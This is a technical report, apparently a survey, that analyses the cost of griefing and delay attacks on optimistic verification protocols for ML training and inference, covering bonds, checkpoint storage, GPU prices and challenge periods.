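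More frequent checkpoints reduce the work but take up more storage. The table is for a 30-day training run of a model with 8 billion parameters stored as 32-bit numbers. Arun and colleagues give similar percentages and rough storage figures for the parameters alone. The other figures are this report's own calculations.

| Checkpoints at each level | Training to rerun | Time to rerun it | Storage, parameters only | Storage with optimizer state |
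|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | 38 hours | 640 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.3 hours | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

With 20 checkpoints, the first rerun alone takes 36 hours. An honest provider can't easily speed it up with more machines, because each training step starts from the result of the last. A one-day deadline would make that provider lose. Verde specifies no deadlines, so anyone who deploys it has to include this time in the nominal delay.

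Arun and colleagues also leave a smart-contract version of the referee's last step to future work. Ethereum contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic, a problem that a client acting as referee avoids.

In TAO, the provider divides the disputed part of the network into consecutive slices and posts hashes of each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger reruns them and picks the first slice whose outputs differ from its own by more than the limits allow. They repeat this until one operator is left. Yao and colleagues measured the cost of disputes with two slices per round:

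| Model | Rounds | Gas | Challenger's computation, compared with one full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text) | 11 | 1.98 million | 0.50 to 1.06 |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 11 | 1.98 million | 0.51 to 1.05 |
| Stable Diffusion (image generation) | 12 | 2.07 million | 0.39 to 1.24 |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 13 | 2.16 million | 0.46 to 1.00 |

The gas is less than a sixth of Shoup's estimate for disputing one false claim in BoLD. The challenger must also run the whole model once to notice the error, so its total computation is equivalent to about 1.4 to 2.2 runs of the model (own calculation).

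The figures in the table cover only the search for the disputed operator. Afterwards, the challenger can ask the provider for a proof that the output lies within the worst-case rounding error. That limit is loose enough that, in tests on Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4% of attempts to change the model's answer stayed within it. The challenger can therefore ask a committee to rerun the operator and apply the tighter measured limits instead. This choice seems open to abuse, because a dishonest challenger could demand the proof just to run up an honest provider's costs.

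### Deadlines and deposits

Only opML comes with a formula for the longest delay. With m verifiers, of whom m − 1 are malicious, Conway and colleagues find that a result is settled within

computing time + (m − 1) × longest dispute

If one dispute could last a week, 20 malicious verifiers could delay a correct result for 20 weeks (own calculation). Arbitrum had the same weakness before BoLD. Conway and colleagues give no limit on what the 20 disputes would cost the honest side. They also assume that every verifier can always reach the contract, so their formula leaves out censorship.

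Verde does not bound delay or a defender's total cost. For more than two providers, Arun and colleagues suggest in a footnote repeating the two-party dispute or holding a tournament. The history of Arbitrum and Cartesi shows that this choice matters a great deal. If ten dishonest providers diverge at ten different points, an honest one may have to rerun ten stretches of training.

Arun and colleagues also merge providers who return the same result, which appears to bring back the accomplice problem. An attacker could return the correct result, represent the merged group in a dispute, post false checkpoints and lose on purpose. A history commitment covering all the checkpoints would prevent this at the first level but, as in BoLD, not inside a disputed stretch.

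Arun and colleagues leave payments to future work and suggest BoLD as a model. The honest provider would then need enough GPUs to answer all the disputes at once.

TAO has a deadline for each round, and a party that misses it loses the round. Yao and colleagues don't recommend a length for the deadline. If each move were given a week, to allow for censorship, the 26 moves of a 13-round dispute could take half a year (own calculation). Dividing the network into 12 slices instead of two would shorten disputes, cutting BERT-large's from about 11 rounds to three. A chess clock, which limits each party's total time across all its moves, would save more time.

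TAO's deposits are meant to make cheating unprofitable. The penalty has to exceed

saving from cheating ÷ (chance of detection − chance of a false accusation)

so a provider who could save $1 by substituting a cheaper model, and who would be caught 5% of the time, must stand to lose more than $20 (own calculation, with no false accusations). A challenger who attacks a correct result loses its deposit and the cost of its own computation. Yao and colleagues require only that such a challenge lose money, which would be true even with a deposit of zero. That deters people who challenge for profit but not a spoiler who is willing to pay for delay. They state no bound on the delay that many challengers could cause, or on what an honest provider would have to spend in reply.

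### Attacking the committee instead

A committee takes most of the work of a dispute away from the defender, but an attacker can then try to overload the committee.

In EigenAI, the operator publishes an encrypted record of each request and result, which anyone can challenge before a deadline. If someone does, the system selects a committee from verifiers who have put up stakes through EigenLayer, a service that lets Ethereum validators use their locked ETH to secure other systems. Each member reruns the entire inference inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps the data private, and votes on whether the result exactly matches the operator's.

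A single challenge to an honest result would make a committee of 30 run the model 30 times. Alves and colleagues describe no deposit for challengers. They pay verifiers out of the operator's forfeited stake, but an honest operator forfeits nothing, and they don't say who would pay the committee in that case. The committee is also supposed to represent most of the staked money, so repeated challenges would often fall on the same large verifiers. Alves and colleagues say they evaluate the cost of a full challenge, but they report no figure for it and state no bound on the total delay.

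The records are encrypted, so outsiders can't check a result before challenging it, and a deposit would discourage honest challenges as well as false ones. Customers can check their own requests, so it might be sensible to require a deposit from outsiders but let customers challenge their own results for a small fee.

An overloaded committee could also punish an honest operator. The result stands only if at least two thirds of the committee vote for it, and otherwise the operator loses its stake. Suppose 10 of the 30 members are dishonest, which the security assumptions allow. The other 20 are just enough to clear an honest operator. If one of those 20 votes late, the result gets only 19 of 30 votes and the operator is punished (own calculation). Alves and colleagues write that the remaining members can still reach a verdict if some are offline, so they may intend to exclude missing votes.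 But their procedure divides by the size of the full committee.

OVIG uses random checks instead of challenges. The provider commits to checkpoints at regular intervals, and the system then randomly chooses some intervals for a committee to replay. The figures below are for a million training steps on a small part of the language model Qwen3-4B, with intervals of 2,000 steps and a committee of five.

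| Share of intervals audited | Extra computation | Committee's cost | Provider's deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | 14.3% | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | 28.4% | $12.40 | $256 |

The measured computation of 14.3% seems low. Five members who each replay 5% of the steps repeat 25% of the training in total, so a designer should probably budget for that much (own calculation).

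An attacker could register as a provider, invent checkpoints without training anything, and leave the committee to replay them. At the 5% setting, each fake job would cost the committee at most $6.20 and the attacker up to $493, a resource ratio of about 80 (own calculation). This is good protection against an attacker with a limited budget, but a thousand fake jobs could still arrive in one day, and Su and colleagues specify neither a queue limit nor a deadline for the committee. They assume that providers keep their checkpoints available, but do not say what happens if a provider refuses to hand them over.

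Random audits also offer weak protection against a provider who tampers with only one interval, since at the 5% setting it has a 95% chance of escaping. If planting a hidden behaviour there would gain the provider an extra $1,000, the deposit would have to rise by about $21,000 (own calculation from Su and colleagues' formula).

TAO gives its committee less work. Once a dispute has narrowed to one operator, each member reruns only that operator. A false challenge therefore requires little computation from the committee, although the members still have to respond in time.

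### Making people check

A scheme that relies on challengers also has to keep them checking when nobody seems to be cheating. Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge" in which the provider first posts only a hash of its result. Each verifier then hashes the result together with its own address. If this second hash falls below a set threshold, the verifier must respond or pay a fine. A verifier that hasn't run the model can't tell whether it has to respond.

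In their example, the computation costs $0.001, a verifier has to respond 0.1% of the time, and the fine is $1. A lazy verifier expects to pay $0.001 in fines, the same as the cost of checking. But responding also costs $1 in gas, which their proof leaves out. Checking therefore costs $0.002 on average, so a lazy verifier would save money. Unless someone refunded the gas, the fine would have to be more than $2 to prevent this (own calculations).

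The method also lets an attacker create work cheaply, because every request makes all the verifiers run the model. With 100 verifiers, $1 of requests would cause $100 of checking if customers paid only for the provider's own computation (own calculation). A provider could also censor a verifier's response and then collect half the fine.

*VeriLLM* (2025) has verifiers commit to their own calculations before they learn which randomly chosen positions they must reveal, so a verifier that skipped the work can't produce the right numbers. Verifiers are paid only if the revealed numbers pass a check on the blockchain. This discourages laziness but doesn't stop an attacker from keeping honest verifiers busy.

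### After opML

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme meant to remove opML's long wait. The provider runs the model inside a secure enclave, which signs the result, and customers can use it within a second. Challengers can still post a bond and dispute the result, bisecting first over the network's layers and then over the matrix multiplications inside one layer. A customer who only wants to read an answer would hardly notice a delay attack, but a contract that pays out on a provisional result may not get the money back.

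The system also requires validity proofs for a random sample of up to about 1% of batches. Chan and colleagues claim, based on simulations, that this preserves 99% of normal throughput, but they also write that one proof takes hours for a model with 70 billion parameters. If a proof took one hour, a 1% sample would add an average of 36 seconds of proving per batch (own calculation). Honest providers would need separate hardware for the proofs, or very large batches.

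Some of these methods are already in use. *Fortytwo* (2025) reports that an opML-based service from the company ORA has processed millions of inferences without a successful attack. It gives the typical challenge period as seven days. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports commercial use of one of the protocols from Canetti and colleagues, apparently referring to Verde. Neither paper describes a live dispute in which an attacker tried to exhaust the honest side, so these deployments provide little evidence about griefing. The 2026 papers on TAO, EigenAI and OVIG don't provide much either, because their economic analysis is mainly about providers who cheat for profit.

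## Calculating an attack when every response is an expensive ML computation

BoLD's designers suggest raising the bond only slightly to cover computing, because they assume that a reply costs much less to compute than to post. That is true on Arbitrum, where preparing one history costs about $2.50 and posting the honest moves costs $720 in gas. The gas figure is for the 60 honest moves that Berger and colleagues assume, at 0.5 million gas per move, 12 gwei and $2,000 per ETH.

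A slight increase isn't enough when a reply means re-running part of a large training job. Suppose the re-run takes 128 H100 GPUs ten hours. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 per H100-hour for November 2026, so the reply costs

128 × 10 × $3.92 = $5,018

or about seven times the gas. The rest of this section rounds it to $5,000. Apart from figures credited to a source, the calculations here are this report's own.

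### Why it matters when the expensive work comes

Computing belongs in the lower half of the resource ratio:

(attacker's gas + attacker's bonds) ÷ (honest party's extra gas + honest party's computing)

The attacker has to make many of the same bisections as the honest party, so part of the gas cost cancels out when a designer sizes the bond. The honest party's computing cost doesn't cancel, because the attacker can make up hashes without running the computation. In a single-level game, the bond has to rise by the target ratio times the full computing cost of a reply. At a ratio of 10, a reply that costs $5,000 to compute adds $50,000 to the bond. Gas alone would require at most $7,200, ten times $720.

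With three levels, the increase in each bond depends on which level requires the expensive reply. The bond at each level has to be ten times the cost of answering a false claim there, and that cost includes the honest party's own bond at the next level down. The table shows how much a $5,000 reply adds to each bond.

| What costs $5,000 | Lowest bond | Middle bond | Top bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a top-level claim | – | – | $50,000 |
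| Answering a middle-level claim | – | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Settling the final step | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| All three | $50,000 | $550,000 | $5.55 million |

The same $5,000 can thus add $50,000 or $5 million to the bond everyone needs to post a claim. A designer should try to put the expensive work at the top level and keep the final step cheap.

### One hundred false claims against one training run

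Suppose a provider trains a model with 70 billion parameters for 10,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. This divides the run into 100 segments. Each segment takes ten hours on 128 H100s, so the whole run takes 42 days. It costs $500,000.

An attacker then posts 100 false claims, each wrong in a different segment. Each dispute narrows to its segment after seven halvings, and the honest party then has to produce a hash for every step in that segment. Doing this for all 100 segments means re-running the entire job once.

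More false claims in the same segments require no more training if the honest party keeps the hashes, because each segment has only one correct history. With 10,000 false claims, 100 in each segment, the honest party would still need only one full re-run at this level. If the attacker also disputed every individual step, the honest party would need a second re-run to obtain the hashes of the operators inside each step. In BoLD, the honest side's computing can grow in proportion to N^L, but caching caps it at one full run per level, or about $1 million here. Without caching, re-running a segment for each of the 10,000 false claims would cost $50 million.

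Caching reduces the peak load much less. The seven halvings take only hours, so all 100 replies are due at about the same time. The table shows the effect in BoLD of giving the honest side more or fewer GPUs, with seven days allowed for censorship and six hours for ordinary moves. It covers only the first re-run.

| H100s available | Time to re-run all segments | Challenge period needed | Longest dispute |
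|---|---|---|---|
| 12,800 | 10 hours | 7.7 days | 15.3 days |
| 6,400 | 20 hours | 8.1 days | 16.2 days |
| 1,280 | 100 hours | 11.4 days | 22.8 days |
| 384 | 340 hours | 21.4 days | 42.8 days |
| 128 | 1,000 hours | 48.9 days | 97.8 days |

The GPU bill is about $500,000 in every row. Each extra hour of computing adds two hours to the longest dispute, because it lengthens both the confirmation threshold and the time honest replies may take.

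A small defender loses because it runs out of time. With Arbitrum's threshold of 6.4 days, a provider with 128 GPUs would have the money for the whole defence but could still lose, because it could finish only 15 segments before false claims about the others had stood long enough to win.

Caching limits the total work, so a designer can choose a challenge period long enough for a defender with, say, 384 GPUs to finish it. An attacker can't then make the defender run out of time by adding more false claims in the same segments. But every customer has to wait 21 days for a result, even if nobody disputes it.

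The honest party can use several clusters at once only because it saved the checkpoints. The steps within a segment have to run in order, but different segments can run in parallel, each starting from its own checkpoint. An outsider has no checkpoints, so it would need 42 days on 128 GPUs to find out whether the final result was correct. For outsiders to be able to challenge a result within a week, the provider has to publish its checkpoints with the result.

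### Dave's fixed rounds

Dave solves the peak-load problem. With groups of four, the honest party plays at most three matches at a time, so it needs 384 GPUs no matter how many false claims there are. But every round must be long enough for the slowest reply.

Nehab and colleagues allow two hours for the moves in a match, which they split equally between the two sides. A ten-hour re-run doesn't fit into one hour. Suppose the designer allows 24 hours, or 12 for each side. With two grace periods of eight hours, a round then lasts 40 hours instead of 18. For a dispute over 2^20 claims without censorship, the difference is

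- 2 hours of moves: 47 × 18 hours = 35 days
- 24 hours of moves: 47 × 40 hours = 78 days

With full censorship, the second dispute would last 67 rounds, or 112 days. Caching saves the honest party money but doesn't shorten the dispute, because each round lasts 40 hours even if the honest party already has all its answers.

The recommended grace period suits quick moves. When moves are slow, it makes sense to have fewer, longer rounds. The next table uses round counts from Nehab and colleagues for a dispute over 16 claims, with 24 hours of moves in each round.

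| Group size | Grace period | Rounds without censorship | Length of a round | Days without censorship | Days with full censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 hours | 29 | 40 hours | 48 | 82 |
| 4 | 14 hours | 17 | 52 hours | 37 | 61 |
| 8 | 24 hours | 8 | 72 hours | 24 | 42 |

The last row halves the delay, but the honest party may have to play seven matches at once, which would take 896 GPUs.

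Against the 100 false claims in the training example, Dave at its recommended setting would take up to 60 days without censorship and 93 with it. BoLD would take at most 43 days with the same 384 GPUs if the designer had set a 21-day challenge period. Dave would still release undisputed results after a week, which probably matters more than the worst-case delay in a market where disputes are rare.

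### 112 terabytes of checkpoints

A common rule of thumb for training is 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameters, their gradients and the data that the optimizer keeps. One checkpoint then takes

70 billion × 16 bytes = 1.12 terabytes

and all 100 take 112 terabytes. This is slightly too cautious, since a checkpoint doesn't need the gradients. The format that Arun and colleagues use for Verde, with 32-bit parameters and an optimizer state twice as large, comes to 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 terabytes for the run.

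Assume that storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, close to what large cloud providers have long charged. (It may cost more now, because SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that demand for AI has pushed up memory prices.) The provider would pay $2,800 a month to store the run, which is very little beside a $500,000 re-run. Saving checkpoints more often costs more but makes each reply cheaper and faster:

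| Steps between checkpoints | Storage | Monthly cost | Longest re-run for one dispute | Cost of that re-run | False claims needed to force a full re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 112 TB | $2,800 | 10 hours | $5,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.12 PB | $28,000 | 1 hour | $500 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 11.2 PB | $280,000 | 6 minutes | $50 | 10,000 |

Saving every tenth step looks like the best of the three options. Storage costs about 6% of the price of the training run per month, and the attacker has to buy ten times as many bonds to cause the same work. In Dave, it would also bring the reply time close to the two hours that Nehab and colleagues assume for moves. Saving every step would cost more than half the price of the training run each month, to guard against an attack that may never happen.

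Sending all 112 terabytes of checkpoints to rented GPUs would take 25 hours at 10 gigabits per second, more than twice as long as the re-runs, or 2.5 hours at 100 gigabits per second. A designer has to add the transfer time to the nominal delay, or require providers to store copies close to where they could rent GPUs.

### Hashing every step

A hash takes up almost no space, so players can hash far more states than they save. Arun and colleagues hashed the parameters and optimizer state of a model with 8 billion parameters in about 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At that rate, hashing one checkpoint in the example would take 175 seconds, or 11 seconds if the 128 GPUs sit in 16 servers that share the work and are each about as fast as that computer. Hashing the state after each of the 10,000 steps would then make the training about 3% longer and cost roughly $15,000.

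The players could then commit to every step at the start, so the bisection would lead straight to one step instead of first stopping at a segment. The honest party would still have to re-run up to 100 steps, since it can't reconstruct a state from its hash. But the dispute would have one fewer level, which would greatly reduce the bond.

Proving the last step of the dispute can also be too expensive. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a validity proof costs at least 10,000 times as much as the computation. At that ratio, proving one $50 training step in the example would cost $500,000, as much as the whole run, and would take the cluster 42 days. Dave's method of proving one large step is therefore impractical for training at this scale. The proof becomes affordable if players narrow the dispute to a single operator. Yao and colleagues tested models with 1,000 to 5,000 operators.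 With 5,000 in each step, the average operator would cost one cent to run and $100 to prove. Narrowing the dispute from a step to one operator would take 13 more halvings, which would cost about $156 in gas at 12 gwei.

The table combines these costs for a ratio of 10. It leaves out gas.

| What the players do | Levels | Computing's share of the top bond |
|---|---|---|
| Hash every 100th step | 3 | $650,000 |
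| The same, but save every tenth state during the first re-run | 3 | $200,000 |
| Hash every step | 2 | $60,000 |
| Hash every step and every operator | 1 | $51,000 |

Verde's checkpoint hashes already have the form needed for the last row, because each one commits to all the operators in the step that produced it. But to use them for every step, players would have to hash all the intermediate results of the training as well as its state. That could slow the run down by much more than 3% and would save only $9,000 on the bond. Hashing only the state after every step seems better.

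### An answer that costs one cent

Running a small model once, by contrast, costs little. *CloudGPU API Pricing*, a price comparison from November 2026, lists Qwen3.8 27B at $0.45 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens. (A token is a word or part of one.) At those prices, a request with 10,000 input tokens and a 2,000-token answer costs about one cent.

In TAO, posting one result takes about 226,000 gas, and a dispute takes about 2 million. At 12 gwei, these cost $5.40 and $48. A bond for a ratio of 10 would then be about $480, and computing would account for ten cents of that. Even at 0.085 gwei, the low base fee in *From 60M to 200M*, posting the result would cost about four times as much as producing it. BoLD's original assumption holds here, but running a dispute game over a single answer makes little sense.

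A service with a million requests a day has to post its results to Ethereum in batches. Posting them one by one would take 226 billion gas a day, and Ethereum can sustain only about 216 billion. With 10,000 results under one hash, posting costs about a twentieth of a cent per request, and a challenger can still single out one result with a short proof that it belongs to the batch.

Batching helps an attacker if the contract treats each batch as a unit. An attacker who challenged one true result could delay 10,000 customers for a $480 bond, or about five cents per customer. The contract should release the undisputed results on time and hold back only the disputed one.

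The attacker can also challenge many results at once. Caching doesn't help the provider then, because each request has a different input. If the attacker challenged 100,000 true results, the provider would need to run the model roughly 100,000 times, which would cost about $1,000. But the disputes would use about 200 billion gas, nearly all that Ethereum can sustain in a day, so block space would run out long before computing power.

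### A thousand jobs at once

Attacks spread across many large jobs are the most dangerous, because each reply is expensive and the provider can't reuse it. One thousand false claims against the single training run would force at most $500,000 of work in the first re-run. One false claim against each of 1,000 different runs of the same size would force replies that cost $5 million and need 128,000 GPUs at once. Designers therefore have to set bonds on the assumption that caching won't help.

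If an attacker disputes 1,000 jobs, a large company that ran all of them has to prepare every reply, while 1,000 separate providers would have to prepare only one each. Dave's limit on simultaneous matches offers little protection because it applies within each dispute, not across all 1,000.

A market could set a limit across all its jobs and pause the clocks of queued disputes. But with ten clusters of 128 GPUs, the 1,000 replies would take 42 days, so the exhaustion attack would become a delay attack.

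*BATTLE for Bitcoin* also limits how many disputes run at once, but to save capital rather than computing. It usually doubles the number each round, so 100 false claims would take seven rounds, with 37 disputes in the last one. The defender could pay for those disputes from its winnings, but it would still have to find 4,736 GPUs. The protocol only requires that the number never fall between rounds, so a designer could cap it at three. The defender would then need 384 GPUs, but the disputes would take 35 rounds.

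### Bonds that follow the price of a GPU

A market that handles both kinds of job can't use the same bond for every job. A $50,000 bond would be far too large for a one-cent answer, while a $480 bond would let an attacker force $5,000 of work for less than a tenth of its cost. The contract should base each job's bond on the most expensive single reply the job could require. It should calculate that reply's cost from the size of the model and the amount of training data, because an attacker who could state the cost would understate it.

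GPU prices vary enough to change the result of this calculation substantially. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same week. Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100s cost $5.97 per GPU-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). With a $50,000 bond, the ratio would be about 14 at $2.74 and 6.5 at $5.97. Prices for newer chips also vary. Sarı's November median for the B200 is $7.99, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts it at $9.52 on November 28. A defender in a hurry will probably pay one of the higher prices, so the bond should be based on those.

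The larger bond can also fund a refund of the defender's computing costs, which Arbitrum does not provide. BoLD's designers suggest adding the estimated computing cost to the refund for each move. For training, the contract should pay once per segment. If it paid $5,000 for each of 10,000 replies that all relied on the same re-run, it would pay $50 million for $500,000 of work, and an attacker who copied the honest moves could collect much of it.

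### Paying for GPUs to wait

None of this helps if the defender can't find the GPUs in time. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. In early November, Sarı could confirm that only 30% of H100 listings were available, though this counts listings, not machines. An attacker can wait for a shortage before posting false claims.

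A defender could reserve capacity in advance. At Sarı's median reserved price of $3.26 per hour, 128 H100s would cost about $70,000 for a one-week challenge period, or 14% of the price of the training run. Reserving enough for all 100 segments at once would cost $7 million, 14 times the price of the run.

The defender could recover part of this cost by renting out the GPUs with the right to take them back at any time. Sarı finds that such interruptible capacity costs about 46% less than on-demand capacity for GPUs of this generation. If the defender always found a customer at that discount, the week would cost it about $25,000 instead of $70,000.

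A shared reserve would be cheaper still. Ten clusters of 128 GPUs would cost $700,000 a week, or $700 for each job in a market with 1,000 jobs open at a time. If the challenge period left five days for re-runs, the reserve could produce 120 replies. To overwhelm it, the attacker would have to dispute 121 jobs, which would cost about $6 million in bonds at $50,000 each.
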